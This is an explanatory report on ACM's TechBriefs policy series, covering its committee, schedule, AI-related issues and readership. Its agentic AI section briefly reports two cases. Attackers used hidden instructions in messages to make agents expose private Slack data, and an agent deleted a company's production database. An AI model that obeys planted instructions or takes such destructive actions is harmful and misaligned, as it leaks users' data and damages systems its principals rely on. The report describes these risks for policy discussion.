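ACM says the main goal of the series is "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". Policymakers are the primary audience, but the TechBriefs Committee's annual report, ACM (2024), also lists the media, computing professionals and the general public. The media matter because policymakers and their staff rely on them and because ACM expects to reach the public mainly through them. The committee also wants the briefs to establish ACM and its experts as objective, apolitical sources of technical information, so the series partly serves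 ACM's own reputation.

Each issue follows a common format that includes a set of statistics called "By the Numbers". Judging by ACM's summaries, an issue also presents a central problem, its policy implications and conclusions. Because the committee is producing a series, it cares more about consistency than other ACM policy groups do, and it has written detailed guidance for authors and other contributors.

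### From topic to publication

The committee treats each TechBrief as a separate project. The main steps, as far as the ACM report describes them, are these:

1. **Topic.** The committee runs a survey of possible topics every two years, with one planned for the year to June 2025. It looks for issues that policymakers are already considering, and for technologies likely to have large effects later.
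2. **Authors.** The committee needs a suitable author for each topic, so it tries to build up a stock of "topic-author combinations". It planned more outreach to ACM members, especially those on the regional policy committees.
3. **Drafting.** A paid contract editor works with the authors from early in the drafting. The committee introduced this step to reduce the work left for its own members and ACM's policy director, and found that it helped.
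4. **Review.** The committee draws on expert reviewers and makes its own decisions by consensus.
5. **Layout and publication.** Layout specialists prepare the issue, which then appears in ACM's Digital Library, the society's online collection of publications, with a page of its own on ACM's website.

An ACM member who wants to write a TechBrief should therefore probably propose a topic and an author together. The committee's report does not describe a formal application process or mention a final vote by the full TPC.

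Many authors already have a role in ACM's policy work. Bran Knowles, who wrote the issue on trusted AI with John Richards, was a member of the TechBriefs Committee. The issue on automated vehicles had seven authors, and the ACM US Technology Policy Committee counted six of them as members. They were its chair, Larry Medsker, and five chairs or co-chairs of its subcommittees. The seventh, Philip Koopman, came from outside the committee. A bulletin published by the global council can therefore be largely the work of one regional committee's leaders.

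### The TechBriefs Committee

In the year to June 2024, the committee had eight voting members and three ex officio members:

| Member | Role on the committee |
|---|---|
| Stuart Shapiro | Chair |
| Michel Beaudouin-Lafon | Vice chair of the TPC |
| Bran Knowles | Representative of the European committee |
| Andrew McGettrick | Additional member from the European committee |
| Kashyap Tumkur | Representative of the US committee |
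| Larry Medsker | Additional member from the US committee |
| John Murray | Additional member from the US committee |
| Moshe Vardi | Expert on editing and publication |
| Jim Hendler | Ex officio, as chair of the TPC |
| Adam Eisgrau | Ex officio, as ACM's policy director |
| Bruce Shriver | Ex officio, from ACM's marketing and communications staff |

The committee met five times that year. Eight people can reach consensus more easily than the 200 or so members of the US committee, but the need for consensus still gives a determined member a good chance of changing a text.

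Members served indefinitely, and ACM recorded the committee's own criticism that the resulting membership "trends older, Western, academic, male, and white". The committee treated geography as the most urgent part of the problem because TechBriefs are meant for the whole world. It admitted that its efforts to make the content less country-specific had varying success. It planned to introduce fixed terms, appoint a new chair and bring in new members the following year.

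Some of this has happened. ACM lists Jody Westby as chair for 2024–2025. Westby came from business rather than a university, but was also vice chair of the US committee, so the appointment did not add geographic diversity. Westby's successor is unconfirmed. ACM lists Medsker as a member for three consecutive periods from 2020 to 2026, the last from 2024 to 2026. These dates suggest that members now serve fixed terms, but also that the terms have not always brought in new people. It is unclear whether the membership as a whole has become more varied.

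Authorship has changed more visibly. A team led from Singapore wrote the 2026 issue on large language models, and its corresponding author, Mohan Kankanhalli, was already on the TPC.

### The schedule and the issues

When ACM launched the TPC in September 2019, it promised a bimonthly series. The first issue, on computing and climate change, came out more than two years later, around the start of November 2021, about when the UN climate conference in Glasgow opened. By 11 November, ACM's web page for the series listed facial recognition, election security, smart cities and encryption as possible next topics, and later issues covered the first three.

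By 2024, the committee was aiming for four issues a year. It had kept close to that rate from the start, publishing 11 issues between November 2021 and mid-July 2024. The seasons printed on the issues are approximate, since the "Spring 2024" issue came out in July.

| Issue | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing and climate change | About the start of November 2021 |
| 2 | Facial recognition | Between November 2021 and August 2022 |
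| 3 | Smart cities | Between November 2021 and August 2022 |
| 4 | Quantum computing and simulation | By 8 August 2022 |
| 5 | Election security: risk-limiting audits | Between August 2022 and summer 2023 |
| 6 | Safer algorithmic systems | Between August 2022 and summer 2023 |
| 7 | The data trust deficit | Between August 2022 and summer 2023 |
| 8 | Generative AI | Summer 2023 |
| 9 | Trusted AI | Fall 2023 |
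| 10 | Automated vehicles | Winter 2024 |
| 11 | Data privacy protection | Mid-July 2024 |
| Later | Accessibility | Between July 2024 and October 2025 |
| Later | Government digital transformation | 23 October 2025 |
| Later | Automated speech recognition | Probably late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Later | Buying or building a large language model | March 2026 |
| Later | Vibe coding | Probably 29 April 2026 |
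| Later | Agentic AI | About June 2026 |

The date for speech recognition is an estimate based on ACM (2025), which described the topic as still under consideration in October of that year. The list may also be missing an issue or two. If it is complete, the series slowed to two new issues in the 15 months after July 2024, then recovered in 2026. The agentic AI brief is the latest known issue as of December 2026, although a quarterly schedule would have produced at least one more.

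Lists of planned topics are a poor guide to what will appear. In 2024, the committee expected to cover website accessibility, abuse carried out through technology, and software development practices. The series has since covered accessibility and vibe coding, which arguably falls under software development practices, but there is no known issue on abuse. Encryption was a candidate in 2021 and was still listed as a future topic on ACM's series page in September 2025. The page was plainly out of date, since it also listed election auditing, which the series had covered about three years earlier.

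### What the AI issues argue

Issue 8, by David Leslie and Francesca Rossi, is about how quickly companies were commercialising generative AI. Leslie and Rossi argue for a quick, internationally coordinated response and for regulation at every stage from design to deployment. The issue is separate from the principles on generative AI that ACM's policy bodies issued in June 2023.

In the issue on trusted AI, Knowles and Richards make the narrower and more testable argument that somebody should check whether the measures companies and governments adopt to make people trust AI actually do so. The earlier issue on the data trust deficit shows why this needs checking. According to ACM's summary, people who understand more about data often trust data systems less, though many people suppose that the public distrusts these systems because it doesn't understand them.

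The March 2026 issue asks whether a government should buy access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or build its own. It has a much longer companion, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which the TPC also published as a white paper. Lu and colleagues compare several options:

- **Buying:** a government can pay for each use of a company's model over the internet, which is quick and needs almost no hardware, but sends data outside government networks. Or it can pay for a private copy, which gives more control over data and can be cheaper if the government uses it heavily.
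- **Building:** training a model from nothing gives the most control and can be prohibitively expensive. Adapting an openly available model costs far less, and the government still controls the finished version.
- **Combining the two:** a government can license a commercial model and train it further on its own data, connect a purchased model to a private database, or run a company's model on hardware inside its borders.

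They recommend judging these options on sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available resources, fit with local languages and culture, and how quickly prices and capabilities are changing. Governments can mix approaches, for example by using a commercial model for routine work and a national one for sensitive tasks.

The authors call their framework neutral, but two features could bias it towards building over buying. Some of them worked on national models, Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus, and they openly say that this experience shaped their guidance. Governments also often keep purchase contracts confidential, so the authors have fewer public examples of buying to draw on, and successful purchases are likely to be underrepresented. On the other hand, people who have built a national model know how much it costs, and the authors are frank about the expense.

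The next issue covers vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI tools write, debug and sometimes run it. The technology news site Compare the Cloud reported in *Vibe coding is making developers faster* that developers had taken up the practice before the industry had agreed on its effects on security, reliability and maintenance.

### The agentic AI brief

Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out a task in several steps without a person approving each one. It can browse the web, change files and send messages. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* summarises the brief and cites a 2025 survey in which 48% of more than 500 technology leaders said they were already adopting or deploying such systems.

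The brief came out after the White House's March 2026 policy framework for AI and the guidance on agentic AI that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with five allied agencies on 1 May. The TPC found that neither document fully settled who is accountable for what an agent does, and it identified four problems.

An AI agent can cause serious damage, as when one deleted a company's entire production database. No case law determines whether the model's provider, the company that deployed the agent or the end user is liable. Courts could still apply ordinary contract and negligence law, although nobody can be sure how.

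An LLM cannot reliably tell the material it is supposed to read from malicious **hidden instructions** within it. Attackers have already used such instructions in messages to make agents expose private data from Slack, a workplace messaging service. This is the best supported of the four problems because the brief can cite both a known technical weakness and attacks that exploited it.

**Permissions.** Users typically can't find out what their agents are allowed to do, and can't withdraw those permissions. Compare the Cloud's summary gives no incident or figure for this problem, which presumably varies a good deal between products.

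Employers are replacing entry-level workers based on productivity gains that may be real but that nobody has independently verified at scale.

The TPC recommends audit trails, standardised disclosures to consumers, and standards for authentication and for delegating authority to agents. It also recommends guidance for healthcare, financial services and critical infrastructure, sectors where existing law assumes that a human makes the decisions.

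The proposed delegation standards and disclosures would help with permissions, and the proposed audit trail would help a court work out who was at fault. But an audit trail would only record an attack, not prevent it. None of the proposals, at least as Compare the Cloud lists them, would test the productivity claims or help the workers affected.

### Do TechBriefs advocate policies?

The agentic AI brief is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of "inform rather than advocate", because it recommends actions to governments and companies. Compare the Cloud described it as a journalist would describe a campaign document, writing that the brief "calls for" standards and that the council "warns", though those verbs may be the reporter's own.

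ACM's publicity is often just as direct. Its news item on the digital transformation issue, ACM (2025), begins with what governments "urgently need" to do and then describes the series as a way to inform policymakers. ACM's summaries of at least six of the first 11 issues contain a demand or a firm recommendation. For example, the climate issue calls for enforceable laws to reduce computing's carbon emissions, and the algorithmic systems issue calls on governments to make safety a high priority.

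The *Buy versus Build* white paper comes much closer to the stated goal. Lu and colleagues decline to advocate "a direct answer" and leave the choice to each government, but they advise all governments to diversify their suppliers of software, hardware, expertise and energy.

The rule makes more sense with the emphasis on "specific". A TechBrief may argue that agents need audit trails, but the known TechBriefs do not appear to endorse a particular bill or propose changes to a regulation's wording, as the regional committees do in their comments. ACM also describes informing as the "primary" goal, which leaves room for others. A TechBrief will probably take a position on what kind of action is needed and leave the legal details to others.

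### Who reads them

By the end of June 2024, readers had downloaded TechBriefs more than 61,000 times, according to the committee's report. Ten issues were out by then, so the average was about 6,100 downloads each. Downloads may have varied widely between issues, and the oldest had been available for more than two and a half years.

That is a respectable audience for a technical bulletin, but the figure doesn't show how many readers worked in government. Students, researchers and ACM members can all download a brief, and one person can do so several times. A download also doesn't show that anyone read the brief or used it in a decision. Citations in legislation, official reports or parliamentary debates would be a better measure, but the committee's report gives none.

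The committee itself seems to have thought that it was not reaching enough policymakers. In the same report, it planned to find better ways to connect with their staff and to respond more closely to their priorities. It also considered making the briefs more attractive, after public relations firms competing for ACM's business suggested livelier designs. The committee was wary because the briefs are too short to lose much text to pictures, but it was willing to replace "By the Numbers" with an informative graphic where that made sense, and to consider an illustrated online cover.
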